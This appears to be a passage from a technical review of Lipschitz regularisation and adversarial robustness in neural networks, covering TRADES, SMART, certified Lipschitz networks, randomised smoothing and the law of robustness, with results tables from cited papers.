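Against small perturbations, penalising the average worked better than penalising the maximum, and penalising both added only one point. The saturating layer, a tanh function that limits the size of the logits, mattered most at the larger radius. The headline result, 78.42 in the table, is 11 points above the previous best method. Without the saturating layer, the same penalty failed on every image at that radius. Such a layer can make gradients less useful to an attacker, but a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients was no stronger than PGD.

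The defences made the network flatter. The largest Jacobian norm found on the test images fell from 13.7 without a defence to 1.32 with all of them. The corresponding Lipschitz constant of the CIFAR-10 training data is 0.36. Even the flattest network was therefore steeper than it needed to be to fit the training labels, so a penalty with a target constant near 0.36 would still have been nonzero.

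### TRADES

One of the best-known methods of adversarial training has almost the same form as virtual adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced it under the name TRADES. They split the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. For two classes with labels $Y=\pm1$ and a score $f$ whose sign is the prediction, TRADES minimises

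$$\mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is a decreasing loss such as the logistic loss. The first term rewards correct answers on clean data. The second doesn't use the label. It is large when a perturbed input can receive a score of the opposite sign.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a closely related expression is an upper bound on the error under attack, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions. Their proof uses the true maximum, but a search during training can find a smaller value.

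In this two-class form, the second term penalises small scores as well as unstable ones. With the logistic loss and $\lambda=1$, it is 0.993 for a classifier whose score is 0.1 everywhere and about 0.0002 for one whose score is 3 everywhere. A Lipschitz penalty would be zero for both, because their outputs never change. The second term therefore encourages large scores, which tend to make a function steeper wherever the classes meet.

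With more than two classes, the resemblance is closer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), TRADES then penalises the largest KL divergence between the class probabilities of the clean and perturbed inputs, using a few steps of projected gradient ascent to find the perturbation. This penalty is zero for a constant function. The paper puts the perturbed prediction first in the divergence, whereas virtual adversarial training puts it second, but the order makes little difference for small changes.

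An example by Zhang and colleagues shows how such a penalty can reduce accuracy on clean data. In the example, the label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The perfectly accurate classifier makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker who can move inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ can fool it everywhere. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. TRADES approaches the accurate classifier as $\lambda$ grows and the constant one as $\lambda$ shrinks.

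The table sets the penalties side by side.

| Penalty | Change in output | Displacement | Across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Lipschitz penalty, for critics | Score difference per unit length, above $K$ | Random Euclidean length | Average of squares |
| Virtual adversarial training | KL divergence | Fixed Euclidean length | Average |
| TRADES, several classes | KL divergence | Limited, usually by largest pixel change | Average |
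| Jacobian penalty of Roth and colleagues | Squared distance between logits | Fixed Euclidean length | Average |
| CLIP | Output distance per unit length | Unrestricted pairs | Largest in the pool |
| Maximum term of Finlay and colleagues | Gradient of the loss | Infinitesimal | Largest in the minibatch |

### The same penalty in language models and policies

Words are discrete, so text can't be perturbed slightly the way an image can. Researchers instead perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) applied a worst-case smoothness penalty to embeddings during fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns a specific task from limited data. They credit the penalty to virtual adversarial training and TRADES. For classification, it is the largest KL divergence, summed over both directions, between the model's predictions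 for a sentence and for a slightly perturbed copy. They interpret it as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity.

SMART limits the change in each embedding value to $10^{-5}$ and takes one search step of size $10^{-3}$. Because the step is 100 times the limit, any value whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest gradient ends up at the limit. This is close to the infinite step size in Roth and colleagues' theorem, although SMART uses a different loss.

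Jiang and colleagues compared SMART with ordinary fine-tuning of BERT, an early language model, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Scores rose from 63.5 to 71.2 on RTE, from 54.7 to 59.1 on CoLA and from 84.1 to 87.7 on MRPC, three of the smaller datasets. On the much larger MNLI, the gain was only 1.1 points. Larger gains on smaller datasets are consistent with a method meant to prevent overfitting. But SMART includes a second technique, which keeps each update close to the previous version of the model, so the gains reflect the combined effect of both techniques.

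*Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2022) later added the penalty to the fine-tuning of translation models so that they would forget less of what they had already learned. *ARCH* (2021), which adds caching to this kind of training, notes that the worst direction for a sample can change drastically between updates, which makes the gradients unstable.

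Fine-tuning may not need the adversarial search. *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (2021) describes R3F, which keeps SMART's smoothness goal but drops the search, and lists both methods among those that reached the best published results. With images, Miyato and colleagues found that the search did help. Random perturbations penalise the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one, and make the gradient noisier. Averaging nine random perturbations per update removed the extra noise on MNIST at the start of training, but the results were still worse than with one searched perturbation.

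In reinforcement learning, the function to smooth is the policy, which maps an observed state to an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020) penalises the largest change in the policy's output when the observed state changes slightly, averaged over the states the agent visits. The paper applies this to TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and reports that the penalty reduces overfitting, makes training more stable and reduces the number of samples needed.

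A smooth policy could earn less reward if the best action changed abruptly from one state to the next. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) proves a limit on this loss for environments whose rewards and transitions are smooth. For any $\epsilon>0$, some policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward and has a Lipschitz constant of order $L_Q/\epsilon$, where $L_Q$ depends only on the smoothness of the environment. Allowing ten times the loss of reward therefore makes the bound on the Lipschitz constant ten times smaller. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it, as was also the case for the smooth classifier that Huster and colleagues constructed.

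## Does it make classifiers robust to adversarial attack?

Terjék's paper does not report accuracy under attack, so the case for robustness rests on theory and on tests of related methods. The most similar method is the Jacobian penalty of Roth and colleagues, which made CIFAR-10 classifiers about as robust as adversarial training did. CLIP brought smaller gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These results are encouraging, but a low Lipschitz ratio protects a classifier only if it scores the correct class far enough above the others. A penalty that relies on searching for the worst case also cannot prove that any image is safe.

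### What a true bound would guarantee

The margin $m$ of a correctly classified image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores $f$, using Euclidean length for both inputs and outputs. An attack succeeds only if it makes another class's score at least as high as the correct class's.

The gap between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ is $f_y-f_j$. This is the dot product of $f$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and that vector has length $\sqrt2$. A displacement $r$ moves $f$ by at most $L\|r\|$, so it changes the gap by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|r\|$. No displacement shorter than

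$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can therefore change the answer. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, use the guarantee in this form.

With $m=2$ and $L=4$, the protected radius is $2/(1.414\times4)=0.354$. A displacement of that length moves the scores by at most 1.414, which is just enough to lower the correct class's score by 1 and raise another class's score by 1. If 4 were the Lipschitz constant of the gap, the formula would not need the $\sqrt2$ and the radius would be $2/4=0.5$.

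On a CIFAR-10 image, a displacement of length 0.354 spread evenly over the 3,072 input values changes each by only $0.354/\sqrt{3072}=0.0064$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual robustness test on this dataset lets an attacker change every value by up to $8/255=0.031$. The longest such perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.74, almost five times the protected radius. To cover it, the classifier would need a margin of 9.8 at $L=4$, or a Lipschitz constant of 0.81 at a margin of 2. The Euclidean guarantee does cover some changes outside the usual test's limit, such as changing a single value by 0.3.

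Luo and colleagues generalise the guarantee to other norms. If we measure both the perturbation and the change in scores by their largest entry, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2, and $L$ must be the Lipschitz constant in those norms.

The guarantee needs an upper bound on $L$, but the search in adversarial Lipschitz regularisation finds only a lower bound. If the steepest pair found had a ratio of 2 when the true constant was 4, the formula would give a radius of 0.707, twice the radius that the true constant would give. Programs that certify networks can have the same problem. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. They also describe flaws that other researchers found in one published certifier. In a demonstration, it certified 98.42 per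 cent of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

### Why a small ratio is not enough

Dividing all the example classifier's scores by 4 doesn't change its answers. The Lipschitz constant falls from 4 to 1 and the margin from 2 to 0.5, so the protected radius is still $0.5/1.414=0.354$. With a target constant of $K=1$, the penalty at a pair with the steepest ratio would fall from 3 to zero, but the classifier would be just as easy to attack as before.

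The classification loss discourages this trick, because cross-entropy is lower when the correct class leads by more. A Lipschitz penalty can improve robustness only because this loss pushes the network to keep its margins while the penalty makes it flatter. If the penalty is too strong, the margins shrink as well.

The extreme case is a constant function, whose Lipschitz constant is zero. If it scores every class equally, it has no margin. If it always gives "cat" a score of 1 and every other class 0, no attack can change its answer, but it is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Robust accuracy therefore counts only images that the classifier gets right both with and without an attack.

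A large margin does not by itself make a classifier robust. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to be 1-Lipschitz has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

### Ratios measured near test images

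Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured a quantity close to the one Terjék's method penalises. For each test image, they searched for the nearby image that gave the highest Lipschitz ratio, then averaged these ratios over the test set. The search took ten gradient steps and kept every pixel value within 0.031 of the original. Their ratio is the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores divided by the largest change to any pixel value, so it cannot replace the Euclidean $L$ in the formula above.

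A similar guarantee still applies. The gap between two scores can change by no more than the sum of the changes in all the scores, so if the true worst ratio near an image is $R$, a margin above $0.031R$ protects the image in this test. The last column of the table gives this threshold, calculated from the average ratios. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Average worst ratio | Margin that would suffice |
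|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 | 13.2 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 | 2.9 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 0.88 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 0.81 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 0.87 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 22.4 | 0.70 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 0.40 |

Near test images, the robust networks have Lipschitz ratios 15 to 33 times smaller than those of the normally trained network. For TRADES, increasing the weight on its smoothness term lowers the ratio and raises robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training methods that impose the most local smoothness also produce the most robust networks. They reached the same conclusion using a second attack.

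Gradient regularisation, which penalises the slope of the loss at the training images, does not fit this pattern. It is closer to a Lipschitz penalty than adversarial training is. Its Lipschitz ratio is almost the same as that of TRADES with weight 1, but its robust accuracy is only half as high. Locally linear regularisation, which keeps the loss close to a straight line around each image, gives a ratio three times as high as gradient regularisation does, but the same robust accuracy.

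Smaller margins are a likely explanation. The attack made the gradient-regularised network misclassify 74 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 49 per cent for TRADES with weight 1. If the measured ratios are accurate, many of those images must have had margins below about 0.9. But the ratios may also be too low, because a ten-step gradient search can miss a steep direction when the network's gradients are misleading.

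On other datasets too, the ratio alone does not determine robustness. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of ImageNet's classes, TRADES with weight 1 gave a higher ratio than gradient regularisation (2,145 against 887) but also a higher robust accuracy (79.9 against 62.1 per cent). On MNIST, raising the weight of TRADES from 1 to 6 in the smaller of two networks cut the ratio from 9.7 to 2.9, but robust accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. Clean accuracy also fell by nearly two points, so the network had become too smooth to fit the data well.

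These measurements show that robust networks tend to have low ratios, but not that lowering the ratio makes a network robust. Adversarial training and TRADES don't penalise the ratio directly. They lower it while training the network to give the right answer, or a consistent one, on attacked images.

### Penalising random pairs

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, did penalise pairs of inputs. Their classifiers have two parts. An embedding network $\phi$ turns an image into a short list of numbers, 16 for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10, and a simple classification head then chooses the class. For each training image $x$ they add Gaussian noise to obtain a partner $x'$, and charge

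$$\max\big\{0,\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2-K^2\|x-x'\|^2\big\}.$$

Like Terjék's penalty, this penalty is zero unless the Lipschitz ratio of the pair exceeds $K$. However, the other input in the pair is random, and the penalty applies to the embedding instead of the class scores.

If the embedding $\phi$ is $K$-Lipschitz near an input $x$, moving the input by up to $\varepsilon/K$ moves its embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. So if the classifier head's prediction stays the same when the embedding moves by up to $\varepsilon$, the whole classifier's prediction stays the same when the input moves by up to $\varepsilon/K$. A smaller $K$ doesn't automatically make the classifier more robust, because it also brings the embeddings of different classes closer together, which reduces $\varepsilon$.

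Khan and colleagues trained each embedding with and without the penalty and attached three kinds of head: a linear layer, a linear support vector machine (which finds the widest gap between classes), and a prototype head, which stores one example image per class and picks the class whose example is nearest in the embedding. They set the target to $K=0.032$ and the penalty weight to 10. The third dataset was Imagenette, which contains ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet.

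| Prototype head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without the penalty (%) | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Clean accuracy with the penalty (%) | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |
| Average length of a successful attack without the penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Average length of a successful attack with the penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Sampled pairs still above the target (%) | 25 | 95 | 55 |

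The attack lengths come from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean distance, that changes the classifier's prediction. On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled that length. When a PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.20, the penalised prototype classifier was still about 53 per cent accurate, while every classifier trained without the penalty fell to almost zero. On the same images, the penalised classifier was about 81 per cent accurate under a one-step attack, so testing with only this weaker attack would have greatly overstated its robustness.

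The gains on CIFAR-10 were weak. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points with either the prototype or the linear head, and made no difference to the length of the perturbation in a successful Carlini–Wagner attack. The penalised prototype classifier was the most robust of the six under PGD, but the prototype head had an advantage even without the penalty. The paper contradicts itself about the other heads, reporting in one passage that the penalty clearly helped them against small perturbations on CIFAR-10 and in a later one that it failed to improve them.

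The share of sampled pairs above the target helps explain the difference between the datasets. When Khan and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 10 to 100 on CIFAR-10, the share fell from 95 to 40 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 75.5 to 67.0 per cent. On Imagenette, the same change cut the share to 13 per cent and more than halved clean accuracy, to 30.7 per cent.

Even when a pair meets the target, the ratio in the steepest direction can be much higher. If the network is roughly linear over the sampled distance, the mean squared ratio in random directions is the sum of the squared singular values of the Jacobian divided by the number of inputs. The average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, so the square root of that sum is about $0.081\times\sqrt{3072}=4.5$. With 64 outputs, at most 64 singular values are nonzero, so the largest is at least $4.5/\sqrt{64}=0.56$. The embedding therefore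 stretches some direction at least 17 times as much as the target allows. On MNIST, where three quarters of the pairs met the target, the same calculation gives at least 0.20, six times the target.

This also casts doubt on Khan and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training already keeps the embedding from stretching distances by a factor of more than about 0.7. They infer this because the penalty had almost no effect with $K$ above that value. Random pairs cannot support the inference, because on CIFAR-10 a typical pair would exceed 0.7 only if the square root of the sum were above 39. The steepest direction could therefore be far above the target without being penalised.

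Terjék's method would address this weakness directly, because it searches for the partner input that gives the largest Lipschitz ratio. Khan and colleagues chose random noise because it takes little compute, and they describe their results as empirical, not certified. They also used only one random start per attack and left testing with AutoAttack to future work.

Their paper shows why an attack used to test such a method should use only the classification loss. In early experiments, they left the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to raise, and the classifier appeared much more robust than it was. The classifier doesn't use the penalty when it chooses an answer, so including it steers the attack partly towards inputs where the network's output changes steeply and away from inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

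### Adding a layer penalty to adversarial training

A Lipschitz penalty can also supplement adversarial training. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*. They computed an upper bound on the largest singular value of each convolutional layer and added the logarithms of these bounds to the loss. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the bounds' product, so the penalty lowers the layer-product bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

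The experiments tested a large Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 against 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), repeated from ten random starts, and against a Carlini–Wagner attack limited to a Euclidean radius of 0.8.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 8/255 per pixel value (%) | Carlini–Wagner, radius 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.4 | 42.6 | 33.4 |
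| Adversarial training and layer penalty | 80.8 | 45.7 | 43.8 |

The penalty raised accuracy under PGD by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.6 points. It raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack much more, by 10.4 points, which makes sense because singular values measure stretching in Euclidean length. On ImageNet, the penalty raised clean accuracy by one point and accuracy under PGD by half a point at the same limit of 8/255.

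Araujo and colleagues also found that the penalty reduced the Jacobian norms of the whole network at test images, even though it acts on one layer at a time. This makes it plausible that a penalty on searched pairs could also help when added to adversarial training, possibly with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, since it would not penalise harmless steepness far from the data. But Araujo and colleagues tested a different penalty, and Roth and colleagues found that a layer penalty without adversarial training hardly helped.

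### Networks that are Lipschitz by construction

Certifying a radius requires a proven upper bound on $L$ that is close to the true value. The most direct way to get one is to build the network from layers that are each 1-Lipschitz, because the whole network is then 1-Lipschitz. Each image's certified radius is then its margin divided by $\sqrt2$, which takes a single forward pass to compute.

Spectral normalisation satisfies the Lipschitz constraint but tends to make the network's slope smaller than the constraint requires. A 1-Lipschitz layer can shrink a gradient but never enlarge it, so the shrinkage compounds with depth. If each of 20 layers shrank the gradient by a tenth, the network's slope would be $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ when the constraint allows 1, and it could achieve only small margins. Li and colleagues prevent this by making every layer preserve the gradient's length. They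 use orthogonal convolutions, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and an activation function that sorts values instead of setting some to zero. Their networks outperformed earlier deterministic methods for certifying Euclidean robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

One way to keep the weights orthogonal during training is to add a penalty that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality, but this leaves small errors, so the bound is only approximate. Most designs instead compute an orthogonal or similarly constrained matrix from freely trained parameters, and some recent ones move the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices at every training step.

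The bound is worth little without large margins, so these networks also need a suitable loss. To certify a radius $\varepsilon$, a common choice charges

$$\max\{0,\ \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon-m\},$$

which is zero once an image's margin is large enough. This loss is close to the reverse of a Lipschitz penalty. The adversarial Lipschitz penalty leaves the margin to the ordinary loss and pushes the ratio down, whereas a network with a fixed $L$ leaves nothing to train but the margin.

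Randomised smoothing is an alternative that works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then the certified radius is

$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this is a Lipschitz guarantee in another form, because averaging over noise limits how fast the probabilities can change, however steep the original network is. Smoothing could in principle give a certificate to a classifier trained with the adversarial Lipschitz penalty. The certificate would hold only with high probability, and each prediction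 would require running the network many times.

### Are Lipschitz bounds a poor defence?

The best-known criticism of Lipschitz methods as a defence comes from Huster and colleagues. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its layer norms. A moderate penalty increased the number of images they could certify, but a stronger one reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Adding layers helped only mildly at most.

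Huster and colleagues traced the problem to corners in the function that the network computes. They add up the sizes of all the changes in the function's slope along a straight line through input space, plus the size of the slope at each far end. They prove that this total cannot exceed $2k$ for a ReLU network, where $k$ is the product of the layers' norms, with length measured by the largest coordinate. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has size 1 at each end. The total is therefore 4, so no ReLU network can compute $|x|$ with a layer product below 2.

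More corners widen the gap between the layer product and the true Lipschitz constant. A zigzag with ten corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of $20+2=22$, so the layer product is at least 11, although the true constant is 1. A certificate based on the product would give at most 1/11 of the radius that the true constant would give. Penalising the product would also discourage the network from bending, which it may need to do often to separate the classes.

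This is an objection to one way of bounding the Lipschitz constant. Huster and colleagues argue that a better bound could give much stronger guarantees than the methods of the time, and the CIFAR-10 data support this. They found that 95 per cent of its images lie at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Half that distance, 2.29, is more than the 1.74 needed to cover every perturbation in the usual test.

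The adversarial Lipschitz penalty escapes the objection, since with $K=1$ it would charge nothing for the zigzag, but it offers no certificate in return.

Other researchers have answered the objection by changing the architecture. A network with GroupSort, the sorting activation of Anil and colleagues, can represent $|x|$ with a layer product equal to the true Lipschitz constant. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, the activation sorts the two values into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer divides their difference by $\sqrt2$, which gives $|x|$. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the layer product is also 1. Anil and colleagues proved that networks of this kind can approximate any Lipschitz function when length is measured by the largest coordinate. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof does not directly apply to Euclidean length, which most certificates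 use.

ReLUs can work too if a layer adds its result to its input. For example,

$$x+2\operatorname{relu}(-x)=|x|,$$

and a known type of 1-Lipschitz residual layer computes exactly this. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Whether the same is true for several outputs, as a classifier needs, is still unknown.

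*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) keeps ordinary networks and introduces a bound on the Lipschitz constant that is provably tighter than the product of the layers' constants. It penalises the Lipschitz constant along the directions in which the classifier is most vulnerable. According to the paper, the method still relies on global constants, which can be conservative, and the bound takes a lot of computation for very deep networks or many classes.

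The objection is therefore much weaker for certified networks, but it still partly holds. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that certified Lipschitz networks often failed to fit even the small images of CIFAR-100, and that most had no more than 32 million parameters. Their network stays 1-Lipschitz with one to two billion parameters, and its results kept improving with size. It avoids self-attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

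### The best results in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training has produced the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues report a record of 74 per cent and attribute it to a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained their network on 300 million images generated by a diffusion model. The best network in Yang and colleagues' table reached 48.6 per cent against a weaker attack.

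*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues in first place on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models in that ranking for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, none of them from after 2024. More computing power alone is unlikely to raise robust accuracy much further. Bartoldson and colleagues used over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train their network, and they estimate that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 per cent, which would take on the order of $10^{30}$ operations to reach.

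The leading deterministic results for certified accuracy come from networks that are Lipschitz by construction. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt outperformed earlier methods in both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Extra data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8 points from generated images, and a separate estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy.

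Certified and empirical figures are hard to compare, because the certificates measure changes by Euclidean distance and cover much smaller changes to each pixel. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues improved certified accuracy by up to 8 points at a radius of 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of that size alters each value by 0.0026. RobustBench allows changes of up to 4/255, or 0.016, to each value on ImageNet, six times as much.

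## Does it help networks generalise?

A network generalises when what it learned from training examples also holds for new ones. For a smoothness penalty, this could mean higher accuracy on clean test images, higher accuracy on attacked test images, or a Lipschitz ratio that stays low at test images although training lowered it only near training images. Penalties closely related to Terjék's have raised clean accuracy, mostly where labels were scarce. Low ratios seem to carry over from training images to test images, but accuracy under attack carries over badly.

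### From one training point to the next

Suppose a network fits every training label exactly and has Lipschitz constant $L$, and the true labels change with the input at a rate of at most $M$. At a test input a distance $\delta$ from the nearest training input, the network's output differs from that training input's label by at most $L\delta$, and the true label differs from it by at most $M\delta$, so the error is at most $(L+M)\delta$. With $L=M=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this bound is 0.2. Raising $L$ to 50 makes the bound 5.1, which is useless if labels lie between 0 and 1.

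A penalty can reduce $L$, but the bound is useful only if a training point is also nearby. If $n$ points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the distance from a new point to the nearest one is of order $n^{-1/d}$. For 10,000 points this is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.4 in ten and 0.997 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, proved a more precise result. (Terjék cites an early version by Oberman and Calder alone.) They consider the function that minimises the average training loss plus $\lambda$ times its Lipschitz constant, the same objective as in CLIP. As the number of examples grows, this function converges to the one that minimises the expected loss over the whole data distribution plus the same penalty. With high probability,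 the mean squared difference between the two is at most a constant times

$$\frac{J_\lambda}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/(m+2)}.$$

Here $J_\lambda$ is the lowest possible value of the expected loss plus the penalty, and $m$ is the dimension of the smooth surface on which the data lie. The theorem assumes that $m$ is much smaller than the number of network inputs. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of about 10 for MNIST. Even with $m=10$, halving the bound takes about $2^{12}=4{,}096$ times as many examples, if we ignore the logarithm. A harder proof would improve the exponent to $1/m$, which would reduce the factor to 1,024.

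The rate doesn't depend on the number of layers, but only because the theorem is about the best function of any kind. It doesn't show that a network can represent that function or that training will find it. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss with a bounded slope, which rules out ordinary cross-entropy but allows a modified version. Most importantly for Terjék's method, the theorem applies to a penalty on the true Lipschitz constant. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient norm at the training points can be far below that constant.

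Their own experiments showed little improvement in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a mild penalty on the average slope reduced the test error by half a percentage point, but the strongest combination of penalties on the average and maximum slopes raised it by almost two points, to 5.98 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the three penalised networks had errors between 21.57 and 22.06 per cent, slightly above the unpenalised network's 21.24 per cent.

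### Fitting noise smoothly takes a large network

Smoothness should help most when some training labels are wrong. To fit one wrong label among many correct ones, a function must change sharply and then change back, and a Lipschitz penalty discourages such changes. In a synthetic example by Finlay and colleagues, 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, and the regularised solution corrected them.

A large enough network can fit the wrong labels and still be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke worked out how large in 2021, in a theorem known as the law of robustness. Suppose the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A function that ignores the noise has a mean squared error of at least about $\sigma^2$ on the training data, so a network whose error is lower by $\varepsilon$ must have fitted some of the noise. The law states that its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

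$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of inputs and $p$ the number of parameters.

The argument starts from isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and similar distributions. For inputs of length about 1, the values of an $L$-Lipschitz function typically differ from their mean by only about $L/\sqrt d$. The chance that any one such function matches the noise at $n$ random points well enough is therefore small, roughly $e^{-nd\varepsilon^2/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so one of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd\varepsilon^2/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

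Fitting noise with a moderate Lipschitz constant therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, whereas fitting it without regard to smoothness takes about $n$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 154 million. The law can also serve as a generalisation bound, because a much smaller network with a low Lipschitz constant cannot memorise the noise. But its thresholds are not exact. The version in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) has an explicit constant of 1/512, and for a network with 1.5 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, it rules out only Lipschitz constants below about 0.01.

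Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Peter proved that the same bound holds for distributions with heavier tails, as long as a measure of the network's complexity, roughly its number of parameters, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For larger networks the guarantee weakens, and Peter constructed a case in which this weakening is unavoidable. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For arbitrary data they proved a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$, and another of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. The second bound arises because some of the $n$ points must lie close together, and their noisy labels can differ. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound barely depends on the amount of data.

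Having enough parameters does not guarantee smoothness either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that a simple type of model that trains only the last layer, on top of random features, stays sensitive to perturbations however many parameters it has.

The law concerns training data and the Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to accuracy on attacked test data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared loss. If an $L$-Lipschitz function has a clean training loss of $\hat R$, an attack of radius $\rho$ can raise its training loss to at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$. Its expected loss on attacked test data is at least $\sigma^2$, because no function can predict the noise in new labels. The difference between test and training loss under attack is therefore at least

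$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

For example, let $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$ and $\rho=0.1$. With $L=1$, the attacked training loss is at most 0.09, so the gap is at least 0.16. With $L=3$, the formula no longer guarantees a gap. The smoother function has the larger guaranteed gap because its training loss stays low under attack, while noise keeps its test loss high. Smoothness therefore does not make a network generalise well if it has already memorised noise.

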